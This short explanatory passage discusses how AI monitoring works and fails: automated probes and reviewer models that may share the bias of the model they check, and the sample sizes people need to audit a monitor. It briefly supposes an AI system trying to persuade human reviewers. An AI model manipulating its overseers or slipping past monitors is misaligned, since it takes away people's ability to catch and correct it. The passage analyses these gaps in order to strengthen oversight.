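Two checks are unlikely to err independently if both rely on similar AI models. OpenAI's monitoring is mostly automated. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and actions, and investigative agents read full transcripts before a person gets involved. Human reviewers couldn't read that much material, but a reviewer model that shares the slant of the model it checks may rate a slanted answer as balanced. An AI system could also try to persuade human reviewers. Levy and colleagues point out that research on controlling AI tends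 to overlook this and treat human oversight as reliable.

People can check an AI monitor by reading a random sample of conversations. If the monitor misses a problem that affects 1% of conversations, people who read 300 random conversations have a 95% chance of coming across an example. For a problem as rare as the distorted beliefs in *Who's in Charge?*, which appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, they would need to read about 6,300 for the same chance. They would also have to recognise the problem, and a slight bias present in every conversation may look reasonable in each one.
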